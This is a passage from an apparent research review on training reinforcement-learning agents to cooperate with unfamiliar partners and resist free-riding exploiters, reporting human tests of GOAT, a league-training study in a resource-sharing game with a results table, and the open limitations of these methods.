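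Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with people, which gives it better support than most methods of this kind. Each of 40 participants played one round with each of six agents. In a kitchen where players can choose between onion and tomato soups, teams with the GOAT agent scored 38% more than teams with an agent trained by GAMMA, the previous best method. GAMMA draws partners at random from a similar generative model. In Counter Circuit, the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect both agents were already close to the best possible score there, so targeted search may help mainly in kitchens that allow more ways of working.

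### Exploiters that keep learning

When interests conflict, an adversary can be difficult without sabotaging itself, because it gains by exploiting the focal agent. A scripted exploiter may give the agent enough practice, or the exploiter may need to learn too. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, mixed pools with learning partners led agents to cooperate, but the experiments were not designed to measure how much a determined exploiter could still take.

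*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) measures this directly with a game about fair sharing. Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, one unit of a resource is available, and each agent either claims it or yields. If only one agent claims it, that agent gets the whole unit. If several claim it, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to whichever agent has received least so far.

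Agents that always yield share perfectly with each other, but a single free-rider who always claims can take everything. If one cooperator defends against this by contesting the claim, both claimants receive (1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5, the free-rider gets 0.25 units instead of 1, and the cooperator gets 0.25 instead of nothing. At c = 0.9, each gets only 0.05, so contesting still hurts the free-rider but barely rewards the cooperator. Contesting when nobody is free-riding wastes the resource, so cooperators have to infer from the others' behaviour whether to contest.

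Savcı trained teams of cooperators to raise their average share and reduce the inequality among them. One team trained against a script that always claims. Another trained in a league. In each round of the league, Savcı trained a new exploiter against the current cooperators, added it to a pool of all the earlier exploiters, and trained the cooperators against that pool. After training, Savcı froze each team and trained a new exploiter against it.

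This table gives the exploiter's share of the resource as a multiple of its fair share. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means that the exploiter took everything. The last column shows how the league-trained team did against the script:

| Waste (c) | Script-trained team, fresh exploiter | League-trained team, fresh exploiter | League-trained team, always-claim script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
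| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

League training left much less for a fresh exploiter to take. At c = 0.9, the exploiter got 20% of the resource from the league-trained team and 37% from the script-trained one. The league-trained agents also wasted only about 2% of the resource when there was no free-rider. Training against a single exploiter that learned alongside the cooperators worked about as well as the full league in the two settings where Savcı compared them. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from training against an exploiter that adapts.

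In the last column, however, a scripted defector that claims at every step took about 65% of the resource from the league-trained team at c = 0.9. A learning exploiter learns that early claims provoke the others, so it waits until the last quarter of the game, when little time remains for punishment. The scripted defector keeps claiming even when punished, and the cooperators gain almost nothing by continuing to contest. League training had taught them to deter exploiters that respond to consequences, which is a narrower skill than resisting exploitation in general.

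The cooperators' objective also matters. When Savcı applied the same league training to three established fair-sharing methods, each either wasted more of the resource or left more for the worst exploiter to take. This fits the earlier results with Advantage Alignment, where varied practice alone did not prevent greed.

### What the methods leave open

None of these methods guarantees a good average with unfamiliar partners, and Villin and colleagues explain why this is true even when the new partners resemble those in the training pool. Suppose an agent earns 200 points with nine of its training partners and 60 with the tenth, for an average of 186. If everyone it meets after training resembles the tenth partner, its average will be about 60. Worst-case training can raise the 60, but the average will still depend on which partners the agent meets, and developers can only predict that.

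Designers who generate partners must still forecast which partners the agent will meet. They have to choose how competent ROTATE's partners should be, or which games GOAT's model should imitate. A habit that is common among users but absent from those games may never appear in training, however thoroughly the adversary searches.

ROTATE and GOAT are also designed to exclude partners that work against the task. Both methods therefore make an agent better at coordinating with awkward teammates but give it little practice with hostile ones. An agent that passes their tests could still believe a partner that lies or keep helping one that defects.

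Rational Policy Gradient differs in this respect because its requirement is based on the partner's own reward. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, always-defect counts as rational because it is the best response to always-cooperate. Always-cooperate is not rational, since defecting in the last round earns one more point with any partner. In a game like this, the method could add defectors to the pool, but it would exclude the unconditional cooperators that a developer might want the agent to treat well.

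Protection against exploiters may not carry over to larger groups. Savcı moved agents trained in teams of six into a team of 24 with one free-rider and c = 0.9, and the free-rider took almost nine times its fair share. The agents coped well when the number of free-riders grew in proportion to the team. A lone free-rider is harder to notice in a larger team. In teams of 48, the cooperators hardly reacted for about the first 30 steps, while the free-rider collected whole units unopposed.
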